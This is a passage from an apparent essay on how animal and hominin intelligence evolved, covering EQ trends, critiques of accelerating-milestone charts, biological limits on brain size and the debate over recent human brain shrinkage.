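Because the logarithm of maximum EQ rises in a straight line, maximum EQ grows exponentially, doubling about every 51 million years (ln 2 ÷ 0.0135). It rises about 1,300-fold over the whole period, but only by 1.35 percent per million years. If generations last ten years, that is an increase of about one part in seven million per generation.

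Humans, with an EQ of about 7, are well above the line's present value of 2.6. At Russell's rate, the maximum would take another 75 million years to rise from 2.6 to 7. Its doubling time of 51 million years is much longer than the 8 million or so in the elephant lineage. The EQ of elephants could rise faster than the maximum because it started far below it and passed through levels that other animals had already exceeded.

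The line is less certain than its formula makes it look. Russell could not measure the brains of the earliest vertebrates, so he used living animals as substitutes: the lancelet, a small fishlike animal with hardly any brain, then the lamprey and the coelacanth. Three of the most recent points are from our own genus. If they raise the recent end of the line, part of the trend reflects one unusual lineage.

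Later fossils also fit Russell's line poorly. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of early mammals that lived about 255 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.52. The line gives 0.08 for that date and doesn't reach 0.52 until about 118 million years ago. One species can't overturn a trend, but it suggests that the early maximum was higher than Russell thought and that the rise since then has been slower. However, Russell's recent points rise more steeply than his earlier ones, which would mean that growth sped up after the dinosaurs.

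The data are too sparse to show whether the maximum rose exponentially or a little faster or slower. The timescale is more certain. Even if the true doubling time were a fifth of Russell's estimate, it would still be about 10 million years.

### How a maximum can rise with nothing pushing it

The maximum level of intelligence can rise by chance, even if nothing favours intelligence. The palaeontologist Dan McShea distinguishes driven trends, in which increases are more likely than decreases, from passive trends, in which lineages change randomly in either direction but can't go below some minimum.

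In a simple hypothetical model, 16 lineages all start at level 1, the lowest at which an animal can survive. At each step, half of the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
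| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

After four steps the maximum has risen from 1 to 5 and the average has more than doubled, even though no lineage was ever more likely to rise than to fall. A biologist at level 5 who traced its ancestry would find four increases in a row and might think evolution had been directed toward level 5.

In a driven trend the minimum tends to rise as well, because simple lineages are also pushed upwards. Sponges and jellyfish still thrive without brains, so the trend across all animals looks at least partly passive. Within a group, the trend can be driven. The mammals Bertrand studied are a likely example, since several lineages evolved larger brains relative to their bodies over the same period. Other lineages have lost brain tissue, as we would also expect from a passive trend.

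Chance alone does not easily explain the speed of the rise, however. The single lineage at level 5 is as likely to fall as to rise at the next step, so the maximum soon stops rising at every step. With a fixed number of lineages, the maximum takes about four times as long to get twice as far from the floor. A passive trend therefore slows down, while Russell's line does not, even on a logarithmic scale. Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*, quantitatively tested this idea, which biologists call the diffusion hypothesis, and found that diffusion may be too slow to explain the exponential rise that Russell described.

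One proposed remedy is to let the number of species grow. Suppose every lineage splits in two at each step, with one branch moving up a level and the other moving down. Then one lineage has moved up at every step, so the maximum rises one level per step for as long as the splitting continues. If each level is an EQ 20 percent higher than the one below, the maximum EQ grows exponentially. This requires the number of lineages to grow exponentially too, but it doesn't require any preference for intelligence.

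The remedy depends on whether species numbers grew that way, and palaeontologists disagree. Jack Sepkoski argued in 1984 that diversity levels off as the available ways of life fill up. Michael Benton's 1995 count of families suggested exponential growth, but younger rocks are easier to sample, so some of that growth may not be real. In 2022, simulations by Pedro Cermeño and colleagues suggested that regional diversity had mostly grown exponentially over the past 540 million years, though mass extinctions and moving continents interrupted the growth.

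More species and more time, with selection favouring larger brains in particular lineages, explain the record better than a single outside trigger does. David Schwartzman and George Middendorf proposed one such trigger, a cooling climate that made it easier for warm-blooded animals to get rid of the heat that large brains produce. This fits the record poorly because parrots probably became intelligent in the tropics before that cooling, elephants and primates evolved large brains in warm regions, and octopuses aren't warm-blooded. None of these explanations requires intelligent animals to speed up the evolution of further intelligence.

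### Do milestones come at ever shorter intervals?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reads the same history as a single acceleration. Under his "Law of Accelerating Returns", any single technology grows exponentially and then levels off, but evolution as a whole keeps speeding up as new technologies replace old ones. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how Kurzweil extended this idea from computer hardware to the whole universe, which he expects intelligence to "saturate" eventually. His best-known evidence is a chart on which the intervals between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, keep getting shorter.

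Erden similarly claims that biological evolution builds up a stock of reliable processes and reuses them. For example, when a limb bone lengthens, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it without needing mutations of their own, so one small genetic change can produce a large, functional change in the body. Erden treats the technological singularity as a continuation of this "recursive improvement".

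The mechanism is plausible and could have made later evolution faster, but Erden's five landmarks give little evidence that the intervals shrank. Using the midpoint of each date range, cells with a nucleus appeared about 1.5 billion years after the first life, and multicellular organisms about 1.25 billion years after that. The next two gaps, to vertebrates and then to the genus *Homo*, are about half a billion years each. Erden calls the gaps comparable, "even somewhat shortening", and argues instead that each one brought a bigger jump in complexity. The paper gives no measure of complexity to check this.

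Kurzweil's chart draws on a larger collection of 28 milestones, compiled from thirteen sources and running from the Big Bang to the Internet (Modis, 2024, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*). Modis converts the milestones into a measure of complexity by assuming that all are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone followed quickly by another must have added more complexity. The calculated rise in complexity therefore follows from the spacing of the milestones and isn't independent evidence that complexity rose.

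The spacing may come from how people choose events for the lists. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), an unsigned blog post, gives a short proof. Someone who wants to cover all of history and also include recent events might naturally choose about the same number of events for each power of ten in years before the present. One event each from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago leaves gaps of 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, regardless of what happened. In general, events spread evenly over a logarithmic timeline have gaps proportional to their distance from the present, which is the pattern on Kurzweil's chart. The post reports that this proportionality accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in Modis's data.

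Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted curves to a version of Modis's list and to another list of 20 events that starts with the origin of life. For Modis's list, with t as the calendar year, the fitted rate was:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t)

The other list gave an almost identical curve that becomes infinite in 2027. According to the blog post, a list spread evenly over a logarithmic timeline that ends near the present would produce a curve of this shape. Bellina and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones and so arrive faster as their number grows. They put little weight on the dates, which are almost impossible to estimate reliably and can shift greatly with the last data point. Their model becomes infinite only when they treat separate events as a continuous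 flow. The version that moves in steps stays finite at every date, for much the same reason as in Ord's theorem.

If the curve results from the observer's position in time, a chart drawn at any date should put the singularity near that date. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum tested this by accident when he extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the singularity should already have been imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied that it isn't valid to extend a chart with logarithms on both axes. That is a fair defence of his forecast, but it also makes the chart weak evidence for it. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and placed the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that his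 singularity was never a point of infinity, and compared it to the horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see. This answers an objection to the word "singularity", but not the objection to how people choose the milestones.

Some AI researchers have had the same doubt about their own lists. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber found that the intervals between notable events had shrunk exponentially over 40,000 years and seemed set to reach zero within a few decades. He then asked whether this pattern was only a by-product of how people divide their memory between the recent and distant past.

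Forecasts made from the lists provide another test, because nobody can choose future milestones in advance. The exponential curve fitted to Modis's data predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, each as important as the Internet or nuclear energy. Modis counted none. A curve that levels off fitted the earlier data about as well and predicted the next milestone in 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) then added a milestone for the emergence of AI in 2023, ten years earlier than that forecast. Neither curve predicted the milestones well, and the test still depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as one. His updated collection includes 25 milestones suggested by ChatGPT.

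Population growth probably explains some of the crowding, because more people make more discoveries. But the lists put the origin of flowering plants, the control of fire and the invention of democracy on one scale, so they don't measure how fast intelligence grew. Researchers can at least measure skulls the same way at every date. On Russell's line, the first and most recent doublings of the maximum each took 51 million years.

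## Plateaus, losses and the limits on brains

Russell's line follows only the animals with the largest relative brain size at each date. Most lineages stayed far below it, and some that had evolved bigger brains later evolved smaller ones.

### Lineages that barely changed

Klotz lists animals whose form has changed little, including crocodilians (over about 250 million years), sharks (more than 400 million) and nautiloids (about 500 million). Sulphur-metabolising bacteria that William Schopf and colleagues described in 2015 show almost no change in shape over 2.3 billion years.

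An unchanged body is poor evidence of unchanged ability, though. The brain of an adult coelacanth fills only about 1 percent of its braincase, so even a perfect cast of the inside of an extinct coelacanth's braincase would reveal very little about its brain. Living members of these groups are a better guide. In 2008 Robyn Crook and Jennifer Basil taught nautiluses to associate a flash of blue light with food, and the animals remembered it for up to a day. If ancient nautiloids were similar, they could learn, but their abilities stayed modest for half a billion years.

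Klotz attributes such cases to stabilising selection. Where surroundings stay the same and an existing design works, most changes make the animal worse off. The animals need not have reached a limit. Octopuses probably descend from molluscs with brains much like a nautilus's, and their brains developed far beyond that level.

Brain size plateaued among our own relatives too. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) reports that australopiths, early hominins, had ape-sized brains that stayed at about 450 millilitres from 3.5 to 2.0 million years ago. *Through Time and Across Traits* cites an analysis by Philip Gingerich in which hominin brain volume alternated between standing still and growing. Hominin brains later grew larger, so 450 millilitres was not a limit, though it could easily have looked like one at the time.

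### Animals that lost brain tissue

A sea squirt starts life as a swimming larva that looks like a tadpole. In *Ciona intestinalis*, a well-studied species, the larva has 177 neurons in its central nervous system. After a day or so it glues itself head first to a rock, absorbs its tail and most of its larval brain, and spends the rest of its life filtering seawater. The adult grows a new cluster of neurons that controls its siphons, so it's wrong to say, as people often do, that the animal eats its own brain because it no longer needs to think. The adult can no longer swim or choose a place to settle, but this loss happens within one lifetime and isn't an evolutionary decline.

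*Myotragus*, a small goat-like animal, evolved a smaller brain after its ancestors became isolated on Majorca more than 5 million years ago, with no large predators. Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà estimated in 2004 that its brain was about half the size of the brains of mainland relatives with similar bodies. Its eyes had shrunk as well, so it was probably worse at spotting danger. Nobody can tell whether it also became worse at solving problems. *Myotragus* did well for millions of years, then died out around the time people arrived, roughly 4,500 years ago.

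Domesticated mammals also tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* used endocasts from 92 adult skulls and found that domestic pigs had brains 18 percent smaller than those of wild boar, well below the 30 to 40 percent loss that had made pigs seem the extreme case. The brains of pigs that went wild in Australia became even smaller, perhaps because of drought and scarce food. Wild boar raised in captivity had slightly larger brains than free-living ones, so diet and experience can account for some differences without any genetic change.

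It is hard to say whether ability fell too, as dogs show. In 2017, Michelle Lampe and colleagues found that wolves could work out which container held food from the noise it made when shaken, but dogs couldn't. The dogs were as good as wolves at following signals from people. Domestication seems to have reduced some abilities and preserved others, and we couldn't tell which from brain size alone.

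The evidence is weakest for elephants. A 2019 reconstruction of the elephant family tree by Julien Benoit and colleagues includes extinct branches in which relative brain size fell after a long rise. This may mean only that bodies grew faster than brains, and there is no evidence of how these animals behaved to compare.

### Two small-brained relatives

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 millilitres, less than a third the size of ours. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools and perhaps some ability to navigate at sea.

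Anthropologists disagree about the ancestry of *Homo floresiensis*. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, a larger hominin that had reached nearby Java, its brain shrank by roughly half. Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister showed in 2009 that such a loss is possible. Dwarf hippos on Madagascar had brains up to 30 percent smaller than a mainland hippo would have if scaled down to the same body size. But if *Homo floresiensis* descended from an earlier, small-brained hominin, its brain may hardly have shrunk at all.

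*Homo naledi* was probably an example of stasis in brain size. Its remains come from a South African cave and are between 335,000 and 241,000 years old, so some are about as old as the earliest *Homo sapiens*. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives its brain size as 465 to 610 millilitres, within the range of australopiths that lived more than a million years earlier. The simplest explanation is that its ancestors never had large brains.

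Its frontal lobe was less primitive. A region active in modern humans during speech and toolmaking appears enlarged, and its folds resemble ours, whereas many early *Homo* endocasts have a chimpanzee-like pattern there. Cofran and colleagues caution that the apparent enlargement could come from how the brain sat above the eye sockets. The endocast they reconstructed is closest in overall shape to those of Indonesian *Homo erectus*, whose brains were 30 to 80 percent larger.

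The behaviour of *Homo naledi* is even more contentious. Some researchers think it repeatedly carried its dead, perhaps by firelight, into chambers 30 metres underground and more than 80 metres from the nearest entrance. The claim that it also dug graves has drawn strong criticism. Its finger bones suggest that it habitually worked with stone, but researchers have found no clear stone-tool industry in the cave. If even part of this is right, the ability to plan depended heavily on how the brain was organised, and a brain the size of a gorilla's could do more than its volume would suggest.

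### Have human brains shrunk?

Some anthropologists think human brains have shrunk recently. A 2021 study by DeSilva's team used brain volumes from 985 skulls, mostly of hominins, covering almost 10 million years. They fitted a line made of straight segments and used software to find where its slope changed. The last change came 3,000 years ago, give or take about 2,000. The slope after that implies that brains have since shrunk by about 11 percent, roughly fifty times faster than they grew two million years ago.

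DeSilva's team argued that people had begun to store knowledge outside their heads and to make decisions in groups, which reduced the need for brain tissue that takes a lot of energy to maintain. They compared these groups to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant can. Smaller bodies could explain little of the loss. By one estimate, a 5-kilogram fall in body weight would account for 22 millilitres, less than a fifth of the apparent loss.

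Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected to the sample. Only 23 skulls, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. Another 578, more than half the total, came from the last 100 years. Farming and complex societies also began at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date was a poor test of the explanation. Villmoare and Grabowski found no statistically significant change of slope near 3,000 years ago in the full data set. When they averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls within each century, the line was flat over both the last 300,000 and the last 30,000 years.

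DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied the following year in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). They removed a disputed museum collection and added fifteen skulls from the thinly sampled period. They rejected the averaging by century because it gives a single odd skull from a sparse century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. In the revised data, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old average 1,458 millilitres, and recent ones average 1,304. They also cited independent evidence from Maciej Henneberg, who had measured some 14,000 skulls and found a loss of 100 to 150 millilitres over roughly the past 10,000 years, mostly in the last 3,000. Other independent evidence came from 718 male skulls in northern China, which showed a 7.2 percent decline since the Bronze Age.

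The reply makes a good case that Ice Age skulls are larger on average than recent ones, but comparing two averages doesn't show when the change happened. The size of the change also depends on which modern average is right. DeSilva's group accept published averages from 1,308 to 1,392 millilitres as fair readings of their critics' sources, and the highest would reduce the loss to 66 millilitres. Ice Age skulls also come from a small number of sites, and a different mix of men and women or of populations could account for some of the gap.

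Other work leaves open how much brains shrank and when. PsyPost's *Brains are getting smaller in modern humans* describes a study by Jeff Stibel, who later co-wrote the 2023 reply. He compared 25 late Ice Age skeletons with 30 more recent ones, all complete enough to estimate both brain and body mass, and found that brain volume had declined by about 5 percent. An evolutionary model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a decline of only about 20 grams, starting around 180,000 years ago. Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?* still treats both the shrinkage and its cause as debated.

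Even if human brains did shrink, that would not show that people became much less intelligent. DeSilva told Live Science that brain size is only weakly related to intelligence in humans. A 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.24. The proposed shrinkage is about one standard deviation, so if the correlation were entirely causal, the shrinkage would have lowered IQ by between three and four points. If DeSilva's explanation is right, human societies became far more capable while human brains got smaller.

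### Energy and feeding time

A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. In an adult who burns 1,700 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses 340 of them, or about 16 watts. A brain twice as large would need another 340 kilocalories every day, even when food is scarce. The share is higher in childhood. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain of a child of about five uses the equivalent of two-thirds of the body's resting energy, and that bodies grow most slowly at around the same age.

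Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that our ancestors could fuel larger brains because they had smaller guts, which a richer diet had made possible. Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 100 mammal species in 2011 and found that species with larger brains did not generally have smaller guts, but did have less body fat. There may therefore be several ways to meet a larger brain's energy needs.

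Brains and computers both need energy, but an animal has to get it by digesting food, whereas a computer can draw on a power station. Physics sets a separate limit, because erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. At that rate, 16 watts would be enough to erase about 5 × 10²¹ bits per second. This limit also applies to machines, but it doesn't imply that they must stop at the level of a human brain.

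Food also takes time to find and chew. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that a person living on an ape's raw diet would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support their body and brain. Gorillas, which have three times our body mass and far fewer neurons, may feed for as long as ten hours a day when food is poor. People spend about 5 percent of their daily activity eating, compared with the 48 percent that Chris Organ and colleagues predicted for an ape of our size.

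Cooking is the most popular explanation for the difference, since it softens food and makes more of its energy available. However, clear traces of regular fire use come long after brains began to grow. Slicing meat and pounding roots would also have saved chewing time, and stone tools for doing both are old enough to have helped when that growth began. Whichever came first, the limit moved when behaviour changed. Because it depends on eating, it doesn't apply to artificial intelligence.

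### Birth and slow childhood

A human newborn has a brain about as large as an adult chimpanzee's, and its head only just fits through its mother's pelvis. The traditional explanation is that walking upright keeps the pelvis narrow, so babies have to be born early in their brain growth. Human brains are about 30 percent of their adult size at birth, compared with about 40 percent in chimpanzees.

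Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this in 2012. They calculated that widening the pelvis by about 3 centimetres would make room for a newborn as developed as a chimpanzee, and doubted that this would make walking much less efficient. In their view, birth comes when it does because the mother can't supply more energy. By late pregnancy she is using about twice her normal resting amount, close to the most a person can sustain for months.

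On either explanation, much of the brain's growth has to happen after birth, so babies are helpless and childhood is long. In *Human newborns have been helpless for 1 million years*, Baisas (2026) dates this helplessness to well before our species. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik calculated that an ape mother raising her young alone could not feed offspring whose brains would grow larger than about 700 millilitres, a limit known as the "gray ceiling". Cofran and colleagues note that every *Homo naledi* brain found so far falls below it. Larger-brained hominins presumably exceeded this limit because fathers, grandmothers and others helped mothers raise their young.

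A slow childhood also lengthens the time between generations, so a larger brain slows further evolution per year. None of these limits applies to machines, although machines take time to build and train.

### Signal delay and wiring

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. Signals travel at about 120 metres per second in the thickest axons, which have a fatty insulating layer, and at about 1 metre per second in thin, uninsulated ones. The speed in an insulated axon rises roughly in proportion to its thickness, which is a problem for large brains.

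If a brain doubles in length, width and height, its volume increases eightfold. Its long-distance axons are then twice as long, and they must also be twice as thick to deliver signals without extra delay. Doubling the thickness quadruples an axon's cross-section, so with the doubled length each axon takes up eight times as much space. The larger brain therefore has room for no more long-distance axons than before, however many neurons it has gained.

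Real brains are a compromise, with mostly short connections and some delay. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that across mammals, the volume of white matter (mostly insulated axons) rises as the volume of grey matter (which contains the cell bodies) to the power of 1.23. Ten times as much grey matter comes with about 17 times as much white matter. If the two volumes were equal to begin with, white matter would go from 50 to 63 percent of the total.

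Thinner axons would save space, but an axon much thinner than 0.1 micrometres fires at random, because the chance opening of a single channel in its membrane can set off a signal.

These limits apply to machines too, though at a very different scale, because wires take up room and signals take time in any physical system. Wires on a chip can be far thinner than an axon, and light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster than the quickest nerve signal. Light in the fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, roughly the time a fast signal takes to cross a human brain, so a machine could be about 2,000 kilometres wide before its internal delays matched a brain's.

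### Why no cheap improvement should be left

If a simple genetic change could make people much more intelligent with only minor drawbacks, natural selection should already have spread it. Yudkowsky called a version of this "Algernon's law", after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last.

The argument is fairly strong for simple mutations. Suppose each copy of a gene variant gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving children, and the variant starts as one in 10,000 copies of the gene. It would reach 99 percent of the population in about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years at 25 years per generation. Our species is more than eight times as old as that. An early improvement with few drawbacks would have had plenty of time to become universal, unless it disappeared by chance while it was very rare.

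Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig added in 2011 that many mental abilities work best at a moderate level. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian man whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, had an extraordinary memory but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed how much they changed from one moment to the next.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg examined the argument in 2009 in *The Wisdom of Nature*, an essay on human enhancement. They recommend asking of any proposed improvement why people have not already evolved it, and describe three kinds of good answer:

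- **Changed trade-offs.** A cost that mattered to our ancestors may no longer matter. Extra calories for a larger brain are easy to find in a supermarket, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal.
- **Different values.** Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which may not be the traits people want. Someone might gladly give up some fertility for a better memory.
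- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Some improvements are out of reach for natural selection. It can't produce certain materials, it can't cross a stretch of worse designs to reach a better one, and it may not have had enough time since conditions changed.

The last group greatly weakens the argument for machines. Natural selection has never been able to try silicon, copper wire or optical fibre, so its failure to build something better from them is no evidence that doing so is difficult. The argument is stronger for drugs and small genetic changes.

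It also assumes that selection acted strongly on intelligence. The University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026) describes an analysis of fossil skulls suggesting that directed selection may account for much less of the growth in hominin brains than researchers had thought. If so, brains are less finely tuned than the argument requires, and some easy improvements could remain.

### Does intelligence make extinction more likely?

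Klotz argues that large brains may be a poor long-term strategy. The best data he cites come from Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found in 2016 that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. This is because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so their populations recover slowly from losses.

He adds that palaeontologists do not count brain size among the traits associated with surviving mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and have varied diets, and many could shelter in burrows or water. He also thinks general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens its owners with extinction. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

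The mammal data come from a world in which people hunt and clear land, which harms slow breeders most, so they may be a poor guide to extinction risk before humans. It is also weak evidence that brain size is missing from the list of survival traits, because few extinct species have endocasts good enough for the comparison. Klotz also compares a single species with a whole group when he sets our 300,000 years against the horseshoe crabs' 450 million. Most horseshoe crab species are extinct, and the comparable figure for primates is about 66 million years.

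Intelligence may not be the only strategy that endangers the organisms that use it. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and some geologists think the oxygen set off a global freeze that threatened the cyanobacteria themselves. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short to judge our own strategy, and that a more advanced intelligence might deflect an asteroid. Even if he is right about the risk, it wouldn't necessarily stop brains from growing, because a trait that helps individuals can spread even if it makes their species more likely to die out.

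### Are humans near the maximum?

Miles makes a much stronger claim in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, that no species anywhere could naturally evolve to be more intelligent than we are. He thinks natural intelligence has two ceilings. Group life sets the lower one, because cleverer animals are better at cheating and large groups of cheats fall apart. In his account, humans broke through it with language, which let them form huge groups around shared ideas. Miles argues that culture rather than biology then held groups together, so natural selection had nothing left to act on and intelligence stopped rising.

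The lower ceiling fits primates badly. Robin Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, which is the opposite of what Miles's account suggests.

The upper ceiling depends on selection having stopped, and there is evidence that it hasn't. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the gene variants associated with long schooling had slightly fewer children. This selection works against growth in intelligence, but it means that selection still acts on traits connected with learning. If selection did stop, intelligence would have stalled because nothing was increasing it, and a higher level could still be possible. Miles's argument doesn't apply to a machine that engineers improve on purpose.

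### Ceilings and costs

Brains can stop growing because a larger one is impossible, or because its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Both produce the same plateau in the fossil record, but they differ in what happens when circumstances change, as a made-up example shows. In the example, benefits and drawbacks are measured in surviving offspring, and each extra step in brain size helps less than the one before.

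| Brain size | Benefit | Benefit minus cost, at 5 per step | Benefit minus cost, at 2.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 23 | −2 | 10.5 |

When feeding a brain takes more effort, selection holds brains at size 2, although size 5 is possible. If food becomes easier to get and the effort halves, the best size rises to 3. Brains would shrink if their benefit fell, as probably happened to *Myotragus* when it no longer had to watch for predators. A true limit on brain size would not change in any of these cases.

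In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues directly tested the drawbacks of larger brains by breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains. After only two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 percent between the two groups. Large-brained females did better on a test of telling numbers apart, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. The population already had the genes for larger brains, so these drawbacks had kept its average brain size down.

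The human plateau looks similar. Both sides in the shrinkage dispute agree that the brains of *Homo sapiens* showed no clear trend in size between 300,000 years ago and the end of the Ice Age. Yet about 3 percent of people have a brain larger than 1,600 millilitres, based on the worldwide mean of 1,328 millilitres and standard deviation of 145 that DeSilva's group calculated. Human bodies can therefore grow brains well above the average size, which suggests that the disadvantages of larger brains, and not a hard biological limit, have kept the average where it is.

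## How fast the human brain grew

Hominin brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, then levelled off. This growth is the closest thing in the fossil record to an explosion of intelligence, but it was too slow to notice from one generation to the next.

### From 450 to 1,350 millilitres

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives average braincase volumes for more than twenty kinds of hominin. The table lists the main ones in millilitres (1 ml is 1 cubic centimetre).

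| Hominin | Approximate date | Average | Range | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus* | 7 million years ago | 365 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster*, Kenya | 1.6 to 1.5 million | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 to 0.1 million | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
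| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 45,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | 1,040–1,620 | over 500 |

The range for living people covers the middle 95 percent, based on the standard deviation of 145 millilitres that DeSilva's group calculated. Tattersall and colleagues give 1,250 to 1,730 millilitres, but this can't be the full range because nearly 30 percent of people would fall below it.

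The earliest hominins had slightly smaller brains than living chimpanzees, which average 405 millilitres, and brain size changed little for the first three million years. Average brain size then rose, but the ranges of different species overlap so much that the largest *Homo erectus* brain was bigger than the smallest Neanderthal one. The measurements also contain errors. Researchers measured one skull from Java at 870 millilitres using water and 959 using a scan.

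Average brain size grew from 450 to 1,350 millilitres in three million years, doubling about every 1.9 million years. At 25 years per generation, that growth took 120,000 generations and averaged about 0.001 percent, or less than a hundredth of a millilitre, per generation. At that pace, the average would have needed almost half a million years to rise by one standard deviation of brain size among people today. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, fitted a line to 233 fossils and found a similar rate, a doubling about every 1.7 million years.

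*Messing with the mind* points out that some of the tripling in brain size only kept pace with larger bodies. If an early australopith weighed 40 kilograms and had a 450-gram brain, its EQ was about 3.2, compared with about 7 for a person today. Hominin EQ therefore doubled about every 2.7 million years. Brain growth became less dependent on body weight in the last 500,000 years, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

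### Other fast lineages

Hominin brains grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. A doubling every 2.7 million years is about 19 times as fast as Russell's line for the highest EQ of any animal, and about three times as fast as the rise in the elephant lineage.

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, made a broader comparison using 1,504 mammal species. They first had to replace the formula behind EQ, which assumes that brain size rises as a fixed power of body size. In their data, the power falls as body size increases, so the same proportional increase in body size comes with about 44 percent less brain growth in the largest mammals than in the smallest.

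With this correction, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as in mammals generally. A few other branches had rates of the same order. The rate was about 21 times the background for Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, over 9.5 million years; 16 times for the ancestors of living elephants, over 40 million years; and nine times for the bowhead whale's branch.

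These figures include change in either direction, so a high rate doesn't prove that brains grew. Venditti and colleagues also looked for lasting trends, and found one towards larger brains relative to body size in only three groups: rodents, carnivores and primates. The trend was strongest in primates, where it was already more than 50 million years old when hominins sped it up. Primate brains grew on more than 80 percent of the branches of the primate family tree, while bodies grew on fewer than 65 percent.

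Relative brain size may have grown faster in some lineages of dolphin relatives over the past 10 million years than it did in hominins. Montgomery, Geisler and colleagues (2013), in *The evolutionary history of cetacean brain and body size*, also concluded that toothed whales had the largest brains for their body size of any mammals until our own lineage recently overtook them.

The comparison with whales needs some caution. Part of the rise in toothed whales' EQ came from shrinking bodies. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, showed that earlier studies had estimated body size inconsistently for whales from before and after about 34 million years ago, which produced a false pattern. That error mainly affects the older of the two rises in whale EQ, not the one in the last 10 million years. If the recent rise is real, relative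 brain size can grow very fast without leading to anything like human technology.

### Jumps or gradual growth

Growth that averaged 0.001 percent per generation could still have included long pauses and sudden jumps. Under the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972, a species changes little for most of its existence, and most change happens quickly when a new species branches off. Brains could instead have grown gradually within each species.

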